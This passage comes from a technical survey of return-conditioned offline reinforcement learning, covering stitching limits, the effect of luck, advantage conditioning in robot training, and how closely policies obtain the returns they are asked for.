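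A user could break the usual rule by requesting 0 in s₀ and 1 in s₂, which would succeed half the time. But this fails for a Decision Transformer whose context includes the whole episode, because no logged episode that reached s₂ from s₀ took the good action there. A value-based method avoids this problem because it learns from the second process that s₂ is worth 1, then credits a₁ in s₀ with leading there.

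The shortest-path demonstration by Chen and colleagues escaped this limit only because the network set its own request at every node.

A neural network might still generalise to combinations that the log lacks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall towards a goal. In the easier log, some episodes went up from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. The small network that Emmons and colleagues used did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer, which has a memory of the episode, failed completely.

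They then added episodes in which the agent starts by moving right, away from the useful route. The small network now failed too, doing no better than cloning the best episodes. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour at the start until it reached states where conditioning on the return led it to the goal. TD3+BC, one of the value-based methods, also performed poorly on this log.

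AntMaze, a set of mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, poses the same problem on a larger scale. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods beat return-conditioned ones on most of the logs they tried, and by the widest margin in these mazes. The robot's movements involve no randomness, so lucky outcomes cannot explain the gap. For each of three mazes, the table averages the scores for two logs listed in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025).

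| Maze | CQL | IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.3 | 81.8 | 62.5 |
| Medium | 75.8 | 81.0 | 0.7 |
| Large | 35.6 | 53.3 | 0.0 |

Reward in these mazes comes only at the goal, so all failed episodes have the same return-to-go. An episode that covers half of the right route has the same label as one that goes nowhere. According to *QHyer* (2026), the return input therefore gives the network no useful information in failed episodes.

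Return conditioning did better than value-based methods when the dataset was small and the behaviour in it was already good. The Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested on 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a simulated hand. The value-based methods improved when trained on 5,000 expert episodes of the same task.

### Relabelling returns with learned values

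If the trouble lies in the labels, one remedy is to change them. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022) do this in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*. They first run CQL on the log to estimate V(s), the return obtainable from each state. They then go through each episode from its last step to its first, recomputing the returns-to-go:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\ V(s_t)\big)$$

When the estimated value of a state is higher than the return the episode collected from there, the estimate replaces that return in the labels of the earlier steps. A Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels as usual. In the three-state example, V(s₂) is 1, so taking a₁ in s₀ now has the label 1. The bad action in s₂ keeps its label of 0, because the estimate for a state changes only the labels of earlier steps. When asked for a return of 1, the policy now goes from s₀ to s₂, and if it has no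 memory, it then reaches the reward.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid, using a log of a hundred random episodes from which they had removed any with a positive return. The best remaining episode returned −10, and the best possible return was 50. The Decision Transformer averaged 15.9, the relabelled version 42.2 and CQL 40.0. The plain Decision Transformer's average was therefore higher than the return of any episode in its log, so generalisation can produce some stitching. But these averages use the best result each run reached during training, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

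In another test, they removed the best episodes from one of the walking logs. CQL generally did better than the best remaining episode, while the Decision Transformer never did. The relabelled version did so only after they removed a large share. In a large maze for a rolling ball, with reward only at the goal, relabelling raised the Decision Transformer's score from 1.4 to 35.0, still below CQL's 53.2.

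Relabelling also copies errors in the learned values into the labels. When Yamagata and colleagues delayed all reward to the end of the episode, CQL learned badly, and on one log it overestimated the values of most states. The Decision Transformer scored 64.6 on that log with the original labels and 30.3 with the new ones. Making CQL's estimates more conservative raised the score with the new labels only to 46.9.

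Later work tries to avoid *bootstrapping*, updating one value estimate from another, which can make value-based methods unstable. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the subtraction rule and requests, at every step, the highest return that any logged episode achieved from the current state. The paper proves that without randomness this does at least as well as any request that follows the rule. In the three-state example, the method succeeds half the time, because the highest logged return from s₀ is still 0.

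To close that gap, they relabel each step with its reward plus the highest return known from the next state, and repeat this over the whole log. In an environment without randomness, where episodes last H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to reach the best policy that the data cover. One pass solves the three-state example. Each pass propagates high returns back by one state, similar to a value-based method, so the guarantee comes from making the approach more like those methods.

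In practice the gap remains. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the version without repeated relabelling scored below 4 on the medium AntMaze logs. Adding a learned value function raised the score on one of these logs to about 50. Lei and colleagues condition the policy on an estimate of how good each action is, learned without bootstrapping, instead of on the return that followed. They set the target to the highest estimate the data support. Their method averages 50.4 in the medium maze and 34.2 in the large one, far above the Decision Transformer but well below IQL. *QHyer* also replaces the return input with estimated action values.

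The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists stitching as a limitation of return-conditioned sequence models. But learning from whole-episode outcomes may hinder stitching less than the three-state example suggests. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) points out that episodes in realistic tasks rarely pass through exactly the same state, so value-based methods also depend on generalisation to connect them. In its experiments with agents that move objects to goals, methods that learned values from whole-episode outcomes stitched, often about as well as methods that bootstrap, and larger value networks helped both. But all these agents learned values, so the experiments do not show that a plain return-conditioned policy would stitch.

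The highest scores come from a method that uses values more directly. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Decision Transformer's training objective but add a term that favours actions with high estimated value:

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation loss} - \alpha \times \text{average estimated value of the policy's actions}$$

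At run time, the program tries several requested returns and picks the action with the highest estimated value from those proposed. On four AntMaze logs, this method averages 76.5, compared with 66.8 for IQL and 28.1 for the Decision Transformer. On three ball mazes, it averages 172.5, compared with 33.9 for relabelling and 13.8 for the Decision Transformer.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on one walking log. The score was 79.4 without values, 87.6 with values used only to pick actions, and 97.7 with values used only in training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new term in the loss, which trains the network to favor actions with higher expected reward. That makes the policy partly an ordinary reinforcement learner that also takes a requested return as input.

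## High returns that came from luck

An episode's return depends on chance as well as on the agent's choices. In a highly random environment, many of the highest returns in a log come from bad gambles that happened to succeed. A policy trained to imitate those episodes will take the same gambles and usually get lower returns.

### A game with one safe choice

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a one-step game with three actions to show how high returns can come from luck. The policy that generated the data takes each action a third of the time.

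| Action | Return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | A gamble that sometimes wins, but never pays exactly 1 | −5 |
| a₁ | 1 half of the time, −6 otherwise | −2.5 |
| a₂ | Always 1 | 1 |

Suppose the user requests a return of 1. In 600 logged episodes, the data policy takes each action 200 times. It gets a return of 1 all 200 times with a₂, 100 times with a₁, and never with a₀. A third of the 300 episodes that returned 1 therefore used a₁, so the trained policy takes a₁ a third of the time. Its average return is

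$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

The policy loses on average, even though a₂ guarantees the return the user requested. Requesting the prize that a₀ sometimes gives would be worse. No other action gives that prize, so the policy would always take a₀ and average −5.

More data does not help, because the reweighting identity gives one third as the correct probability of a₁ given a return of 1, and a larger log only makes the estimate more precise. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The return-conditioned agent did no better when they increased the log from 5% of its full size to all 5 million steps.

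Filtering by return distorts the odds. Among the episodes that returned 1, every a₁ gamble won, because the losing gambles are labeled with a different return. In a game without randomness, a return-conditioned policy can replay the data policy's successful episodes by copying their actions. In this game, half of the gambles lose, so no policy can reliably reproduce those wins.

The gap can be much larger. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always returns 10 and one that returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A policy asked for 100 picks the second action and gets an average return of 1.

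This weakness mostly doesn't show up on standard benchmarks. Paster and colleagues point out that simulated walking robots and Atari games involve little or no randomness, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. The Decision Transformer's good scores on those tasks are therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with driving or conversation, where much of what happens is outside the agent's control.

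### How much randomness a request can tolerate

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its request. Their theorem covers episodes of H steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, and a policy π_f that has learned the conditional probabilities perfectly from unlimited data. The function f gives the requested return in each state, s₁ is the starting state, and G is the return that the data policy β goes on to collect. The theorem makes three assumptions:

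1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the data policy obtains the requested return with probability at least α, so P_β(G = f(s₁) | s₁) ≥ α.
2. **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state. The probability that either of them turns out differently is at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
3. **A consistent request.** The request falls by the amount of each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The usual subtraction rule ensures this.

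Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The first term on the left is the requested return, averaged over the possible starting states. J(π_f) is the average return the policy obtains, so the left-hand side is the average shortfall.

If the environment has no randomness, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall. Otherwise the ratio ε/α matters most, as a rough count shows. At most a fraction εH of all episodes include an unusual event, but those episodes could all be among the ones that obtained the requested return, and these may make up only a fraction α of the log. Luck could then explain up to εH/α of the successes that the policy imitates, and each failure to repeat that luck can reduce the reward by up to H.

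For example, suppose episodes last 10 steps and ε is 0.001. If the data policy obtains the requested return in one episode out of ten, the average shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. If it does so in one out of a hundred, the limit rises to 10.2, which exceeds the largest possible return of 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. High returns are often rare in a log, which makes the guarantee weakest for the returns users most want to request.

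Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with one-step examples that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. In one example, with ε = 0.01, action a₁ always returns 0.99, while a₂ returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The data policy takes each action half of the time. Only a₂ can return 1, so a policy asked for 1 always takes a₂ and averages 0.01. Plain behaviour cloning would do far better, because the data policy averages 0.5. Here the user could fix the problem by requesting 0.99, since the policy would then always take a₁.

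In another example, no requested return makes the policy choose the better action reliably. Action a₁ returns 1 with probability 0.99, a₂ returns 1 with probability 0.01, and both otherwise return 0. The data policy takes a₁ only 1% of the time. In 10,000 episodes, it takes a₁ 100 times and gets a return of 1 in 99 of them. It takes a₂ 9,900 times and also gets a return of 1 in 99 of them. A policy asked for 1 therefore takes each action half of the time and averages 0.5, while always taking a₁ would average 0.99. The only other return in the log is 0, and a policy asked for 0 takes a₂ almost every time.

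Yang and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 samples from games of this kind, varying how often the better action appeared in the log. The return-conditioned policy favored neither action, as the calculation predicts. The same was true of a policy that cloned only the winning episodes, which amounts to always requesting a win.

Still, an average of 0.5 is a large improvement on the data policy, which averages about 0.02. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that exact conditioning on success always gives a policy at least as good as the data policy, though it mostly leaves aside the effects of limited data and imperfect networks. This is consistent with the example in which conditioning did worse than cloning, because asking for a return of 1 did double the probability of getting exactly 1, from 0.005 to 0.01, but the policy gave up an almost equally good return to do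 it. The guarantee is useful only when "success" covers everything the user cares about.

### When a policy can reliably meet a request

Paster and colleagues ask which requests a policy could meet every time. They allow a request to be any property z of an episode, such as its return, its final state, or a label for the kind of behaviour in it. They assume that z sometimes occurs in the log and that the policy has learned the conditional probabilities perfectly, given the whole episode so far. The policy then meets the request every time if, and only if, at every step

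$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

Both probabilities refer to the data policy's episodes. The left side is the probability of the next state given everything up to that point, and the right side also conditions on the episode having property z. When the two are equal, knowing that the request was met gives no extra information about the environment's random transitions.

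In the gambling game, a return of 1 fails this test because the probability of winning after a₁ is one half, but becomes 1 given that the return was 1. The property "the agent took a₂" passes because it concerns only the agent's choice.

The policy also needs the episode's history as input. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, with no randomness in the environment, and is asked for two matching choices. If all four combinations are equally common in the log, a policy given only the current state makes the second choice at random, so it fails half the time. Its average return is still correct, and Yang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally when rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action.

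Luck usually affects the return of a single episode but not the average return of a policy. The fixes below therefore replace the episode's return with a quantity that describes the agent's own contribution.

### Grouping episodes by behaviour

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, first sorts episodes into clusters that reflect what the agent did, then calculates each cluster's average return. Finally, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy with these averages as labels.

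Finding the clusters is the hard part. A network reads each episode and assigns it to a cluster, I. A second network uses the cluster to help predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next state. The clustering is good if it helps with the actions but not with the next state. The loss for the first two networks combines both aims:

$$L = -\lambda_1 \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \lambda_2 \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

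The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms of the loss. Training alternates between reducing this loss and improving the third network's predictions, so the clustering network has to remove any information about chance events that the third network could use. With only the second term, the clustering network could minimise the loss by putting every episode in the same cluster.

In the gambling game, a good clustering gives each action its own cluster, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. Every a₁ episode now has the label −2.5, whether the gamble won or lost. Only a₂ has the label 1, so a policy asked for 1 always takes a₂.

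Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this game and two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the log comes from a policy that always plays there. In their version of 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile, and the log mixes random play with expert play. The average return cannot exceed 1 in any of the three games.

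| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs, using the requested return that worked best. ESPER does at least as well as both alternatives in every game. CQL, the value-based method, also solves the gambling game, because it estimates each action's average return and so counts the losses. The size of ESPER's lead in Connect Four is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the return-conditioned agent averaged no more than 0.2 in that game.

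"You Can't Count on Luck" also tested its explanation more directly by training several versions of ESPER on the gambling game with different settings. The versions whose clusters helped to predict the next state performed worse, as we would expect if leaked information about luck is the problem.

ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and training two networks against each other is sensitive to the settings. A log can also have many valid clusterings, so results vary between runs. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER accounts for randomness in the next state but not in the reward. They also note that two very different behaviours with the same average return get the same label, so the policy may mix them.

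### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues' method, *Dichotomy of Control*, avoids mixing behaviours by giving the policy a richer description of the future than a single number. During training, a network summarises the next 20 steps of an episode as a vector, z, and the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the history and z.

This alone would not solve the problem, because z could include the outcome of a gamble. Yang and colleagues therefore require that z carry no information about the coming reward or next state beyond what the history and the action already provide:

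$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In practice, training uses a penalty that pushes both MI terms towards zero. Earlier methods limited the total amount of information in z, which is less precise because a tight limit also removes information about the agent's own choices, while a loose one leaves in information about luck.

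The entries of z have no obvious meaning, so a user could not sensibly choose them. At the start of an episode, the program samples many values of z that are plausible from the starting state. Another network, trained on the returns in the log, predicts the average return for each value, and the policy uses the one with the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals this prediction if the information constraint holds, the log reflects the real environment, and the networks have learned perfectly.

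The method chose the better action in the two-action games where return conditioning had failed. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways, using logs from a trained agent that took some of its actions at random. The method performed about as well as the Decision Transformer when 30% of the actions were random, and better when 50% were. At 70%, it still performed reasonably well, while the Decision Transformer did little better than behaviour cloning. The method also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not solve the stitching problem.

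### Conditioning on advantage

A simpler repair conditions on how good an action is on average. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between two expected returns:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average return from s over all the actions the policy might take. In the gambling game, the data policy's average return is about −2.17. The advantages are therefore −2.83 for a₀, −0.33 for a₁ and 3.17 for a₂. A policy conditioned on an advantage of 3.17 always takes a₂.

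Kumar and colleagues tried conditioning on advantage in 2019, and *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined it with a transformer. *ACT* learns action values (Q) and state values (V) from the log by bootstrapping, which also helps with stitching. It then labels each recorded action with its estimated advantage and trains the transformer to predict the action from the history and that label. At run time, another network estimates the highest advantage available in the current state, and the program requests that advantage.

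How well this removes luck depends on how the advantage is estimated. Gao and colleagues use two estimators. The first is Q − V, which averages over everything that could happen after the action. The second uses some of the rewards that actually followed, and a setting controls how many. At one extreme, the estimate is the episode's full return minus V, which is equivalent to conditioning on the return and brings the original problem back. A winning a₁ gamble would then have the label 1 − (−2.17) = 3.17, the same as a₂.

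With the first estimator, the method learned to make the 128 tile in every game of 2048, outperforming ESPER. It also beat the Decision Transformer on walking robots with added noise. Even on the nine standard walking logs, which have no randomness, it averaged 79.6 against the Decision Transformer's 72.2. For these logs, it used a version of the second estimator that relies heavily on learned values.

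### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used advantage conditioning on a much larger scale. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training a model that controls two robot arms based on camera images and a written instruction. The company applied it to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

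People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step until the end, with a large extra penalty for failing, so the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took. A separate network learns V by predicting these returns from the log, without bootstrapping.

RECAP then reduces each advantage to a yes-or-no label. During training, the model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the estimated advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the model also learns to act without it. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the person's actions are always labeled positive. In use, the model's input includes the positive label. The company can then collect more attempts, update the value network and train the policy again.

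If the advantages were exact, conditioning the policy on the "positive" label would remove the actions below the threshold and leave the rest in their original proportions. Amin and colleagues rely on a more general result that a policy conditioned this way is at least as good as the data policy, as long as the probability of a positive label rises with the true advantage.

RECAP's actual estimates leave some luck in. During pre-training, the advantage is the whole episode's return minus V, so an action can get a positive label because of good fortune much later in the episode. Amin and colleagues accept this noise because the calculation needs only one prediction from the value network, and they found that it worked well on a large and varied dataset. For later training on a specific task, they look only 50 steps ahead:

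$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+49} + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

Luck within those 50 steps still affects the label, but V replaces whatever happened afterwards with an average.

The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test that required a folded T-shirt's collar to face up, its success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts.

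These gains come partly from the new practice data and, on some tasks, from human corrections. To isolate the effect of advantage conditioning, Amin and colleagues used the same robot data for a T-shirt and shorts task to train policies with two other methods: advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly, and a version of PPO, a policy-gradient method. RECAP completed far more tasks per hour than either. But the alternatives started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels, which may explain part of the difference.

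### What a learned value estimate costs

Conditioning on advantage requires value estimates, which return conditioning was meant to avoid, and those estimates can be wrong. Looking further ahead when estimating advantage relies more on recorded rewards and less on the network, which reduces the effect of the network's errors but increases the effect of luck.

Gao and colleagues' method loses some of the Decision Transformer's strength with delayed rewards. When they moved all the reward to the end of the episode in four walking logs, the Decision Transformer averaged 88.0 and their method 81.7, even though they had switched to the estimator closest to the plain return. The value-based methods did worse, with IQL at 62.7 and CQL at 13.4.

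Turning the estimate into a yes-or-no label adds another source of error, because a small mistake near the threshold flips the label. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on a bowl-stacking task. A value estimator modelled on RECAP's was almost always right when it gave a positive label, but it missed 29% of the moments that people had marked as positive. A network trained to predict the label directly missed 21%.

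The same work found that a label in the text input may have little influence on the robot's movements, and that feeding the label into every layer of the network that generates the movements gave it more influence. With both changes, the robot succeeded in 90.0% of attempts at stacking bowls, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method, and in 56.7% of attempts at hanging a key, compared with 33.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts. The new labels also measure progress through the task rather than true advantage, because the network learns them from how far apart two moments are in a demonstration.

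Some recent systems depend even more on learned estimates. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot's failed attempts become training data after a program replaces the actions that caused the failure. One network predicts what the new actions would have led to, and another estimates the value of that outcome. The advantage label for a new action is therefore based on a predicted outcome rather than an observed one. This lets the robot learn more from each failure, but errors in either network can make a bad action look good.

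Another option is to strengthen the label's effect at run time. *Value as Memory* (2026) combines the robot policy's outputs with and without the positive label, and can push the result further in the label's direction. Amin and colleagues found that pushing too far drives actions to the edge of what the model has learned and can make the robot move too aggressively. They mainly adjust the threshold instead.

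Conditioning on advantage also makes the request harder to interpret. A user who asks for a return of 16 can check whether the policy got 16. An advantage is relative to the policy that collected the data, so the same number represents different performance after the data changes. In RECAP's later rounds, the threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's latest attempts count as positive. "Positive" therefore means better than most of the robot's recent attempts, and that standard changes as the robot improves.

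Using advantage also does not ensure that the policy responds to the request. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tested the advantage-conditioned version of Kumar and colleagues' method on 20 simulated tasks. It requested advantages at different distances above the average in the data, and performance was effectively the same for all of them.

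## Whether the return obtained follows the return requested

A policy *follows the request* if the return it obtains matches the return the user asked for. A high score alone does not show this. In the corridor, a policy that always went straight to the large prize would earn 16 whatever return was requested. Much of the literature treats the request only as a setting to tune for the best score. For example, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* describes very low requests as harmful to performance, although a policy that follows such a request should obtain a low return.

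Following the request matters to users who want different levels of performance from one network. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, give the example of a game developer who needs opponents for beginners as well as experts. It is also a check on the theory, which predicts that without randomness a perfectly trained policy obtains any logged return on request. If a real policy misses such a return, the fault lies in the network, its training or the amount of data. (Requests beyond the log are a separate problem.)

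### Early results

To test a trained policy, researchers run it many times at each of several requested returns and plot the average return obtained against the return requested. The plot is a diagonal line if the policy always obtains the return requested, and a flat line if the request has no effect.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an upside-down reinforcement learning agent that had learned the lunar-landing task. They ran 100 episodes for each requested return and found a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained returns. Later in training, the agent's data came mostly from episodes close to the maximum return, so the network must have retained what it learned earlier about landing badly.

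Some other agents were less responsive. When reward was delayed to the end of the episode, one agent followed its requests closely, but another that differed only in its random seed scored above 200 for most requests and lower only when asked for very little. In the game built on Doom, where monsters appear and shoot at random, higher requests made the returns more variable but not higher on average.

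Chen and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for the Decision Transformer in 2021. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. The robot curves came from medium-replay logs.

The correlation between requested and obtained returns can be high even when the request has little effect. If requests for 0, 50 and 100 produced returns of 49, 50 and 51, the correlation would be perfect. Later work therefore measures the difference between the return requested and the return obtained.

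### Where the return input has little effect

For each log, Tanaka and colleagues picked seven evenly spaced requests between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns. They measured the average gap between requested and obtained returns on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. A policy that always got the same return would have an average gap of at least 28.6. The table averages their results over four simulated robots and includes their own design, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer.

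| Log | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

On the medium-replay logs, the plain Decision Transformer had errors of 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker, which agrees with the 2021 curves. On the medium logs, which each came from a single policy, it did about as badly on average as a policy that ignores the requested return.

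Tanaka and colleagues attribute the mismatch between requested and obtained returns to how the transformer divides its attention. The attention weights sum to 1 across the tokens in view, so more attention to some tokens leaves less for the others. In a model trained on the medium-replay log of a four-legged robot, the ant, the state token used to predict the action gave most of its first-layer attention to state tokens and very little to returns. The ant also collected far more than the requested return at every target tested. Its return-to-go fell at an almost constant rate and ended well below zero, so the robot kept earning reward at about the same pace after it had met the request.

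Their design separates the returns from the states and actions, then brings them back in two ways. The first is an extra attention layer in which each state or action token i can attend only to returns:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

The vector v_j is computed from the j-th return in the context, and α_ij is its share of attention. The shares still add up to 1, but they now all go to returns. The network adds z_i to the token's own vector, using learned weights to control how much z_i contributes. The second change rescales and shifts each state and action vector using the return from the same step. Wang and colleagues later applied the same operation at the network's output, although their main tests measured top scores.

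Together, the two changes reduced the average error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on four Atari games. The Atari figure depends heavily on Qbert, where the plain model's error was 184.1 with a standard error of 137. On the robots' medium-replay logs, rescaling and shifting alone reduced the error more than the extra attention layer alone. This makes it less likely that low attention was the main cause, because rescaling and shifting work outside the attention mechanism. On Atari, the attention layer alone did at least as well as rescaling and shifting.

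Neither change helped much on HalfCheetah's medium log, where the error fell from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the log's returns clustering in a narrow part of the range.

The training objective suggests why such a log is a problem. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a network can give the command very small weights and still reduce its loss, especially when its data lack variety. For the cross-entropy loss, the most that the return input can save per action is

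$$H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, R) = \mathrm{MI}(A; R \mid S)$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the action. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so one action barely changes the total, and the total reveals little about that action. In a mixed log, the return also indicates which policy was acting, and this helps to predict every action in the episode. A log from a single policy offers no such clue, so training gains little by using the return.

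### Training on the order of requests

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) introduces Q-ALIGN DT, a training method meant to make the return obtained follow the return requested. It penalises the network when a higher request leads to a worse action. The method relies on a critic, a second network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action.

During training, the policy proposes an action â for a recorded state. The program then shifts all the returns in view by the same random amount δ, and the policy proposes a second action, â^δ. If δ is positive, the critic should rate the second action at least as highly as the first, and if δ is negative, no more highly. Otherwise, the loss includes the difference:

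$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,(Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)) < 0\big]\;\big|Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\big|$$

The first factor is 1 when the order is wrong and 0 when it is right. For example, if raising the request lowers the estimated value from 400 to 390, the penalty is 10. The total loss is the usual imitation loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

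The policy has to learn to obtain 60 when asked for 60 by imitating the log, because the ordering loss does not require this. Yang and Zhang also tried a version that kept pushing the two values apart after they were in the right order. With that version, the top score on the medium logs fell from 102.5 to 42.9 for Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 for Walker.

Requiring that the chosen action's value never fall as the requested return rises should let the network find a good policy with less data, because there are fewer candidates. With four actions and five possible requests, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign an action to each request in a given state, and only 56 of them meet this requirement. The benefit depends on the critic ranking the actions correctly.

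A critic that only learns how well the data policy does would give poor guidance about high requests. Yang and Zhang therefore keep training it alongside the policy, with this target for each recorded action:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{i+1},\ \pi(s_{i+1}, R_{i+1} + \Delta)\big)$$

The discount γ is 0.99, and Δ is a fixed increase in the requested return. The critic estimates an action's value as the return the policy could collect afterwards if the user asked for more. With Δ at zero, the estimates stay close to the data policy's values. With a very large Δ, they approach the best values the logged data can support, as in ordinary Q-learning, but training can become unstable.

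Yang and Zhang's method depends on continuing to train the critic. When they froze it after its initial training, the average error on the medium logs rose from 9.2 to 28.0, worse than the plain Decision Transformer's 25.3. When asked for low returns, the robots often collapsed within the first few steps. The critic is less reliable when rewards are rare. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with actual returns on Hopper's medium log, but only 0.26 on one of the AntMaze logs.

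To measure how closely the return obtained follows the return requested, Yang and Zhang requested returns across each robot's range in steps of 100 and ran 30 episodes for each request. They calculated the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two returns, on the usual scale where 100 is expert level. The error averaged over nine walking logs was 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, 18.6 for the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer and 21.4 for the plain Decision Transformer. But the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had the lowest error on two of the three Hopper logs.

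A method can improve the top score while making the request less effective. Hu and colleagues' transformer, which adds a value term to the loss and scored well in the mazes, had an error of 34.2. That term favours high-value actions whatever the request, so the transformer tends to perform well even when the user asks for less.

In another test, the robot had to run at a given speed, controlled only by the requested return. The models had learned from HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, where faster running earns more. Yang and Zhang tried 40 requests for the slowest target speed and 40 for the fastest, then interpolated between the best request for each. At each of 200 steps, the robot lost reward equal to the gap between its speed and the target, plus a small penalty for effort. Total reward averaged −142.3 for Q-ALIGN DT and −764.6 for the Decision Transformer. The average speed error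 was therefore at most about 0.7 for Q-ALIGN DT and 3.8 for the Decision Transformer, with targets between 0 and 3.

### What a very high request does in theory

Yang and Zhang prove that, under ideal conditions, extreme requests turn Q-ALIGN DT into a policy that picks the action its critic rates highest:

$$\lim_{R \to \infty} \pi(s, R) = \arg\max_a Q(s, a)$$

The proof covers the case where the requested return is higher than every return in the log. No recorded action is labeled with that return, so the imitation loss has no effect there, leaving only the ordering loss. The ordering loss reaches zero only if the critic rates the chosen action at least as highly as every action the policy takes at lower requests. If those actions include every possible action, the chosen action must have the highest value.

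The theorem assumes that the log contains every action in every state, that the network imitates the log exactly, and that the critic is fixed. A real network uses the same parameters for extreme and ordinary requests, so what it learns from ordinary requests limits which actions it can choose for extreme ones. Even if the theorem held exactly, the policy would maximise the critic's estimates, including their errors. Still, the theorem shows that adding a critic can make the requested return control how much the policy imitates and how much it maximises, which matters for whether reward becomes such a policy's goal.

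### Why the 2021 and 2026 results differ

Chen and colleagues found that the return obtained on HalfCheetah matched the return requested almost perfectly, whereas Yang and Zhang report that Decision Transformers on HalfCheetah barely respond to the request. Much of the difference probably comes from which returns they requested. For all three of a robot's logs, Yang and Zhang requested returns across the same range, from about the level of random play to expert level. Cloning HalfCheetah's medium log gives a score of about 43, so more than half of their requests for that log were probably higher than any return in it.

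A simple calculation shows how much this affects the error. Suppose the requests cover the scale from 0 to 100 evenly and the policy's top score is c. If it ignores the request and always scores c, its root-mean-square error is

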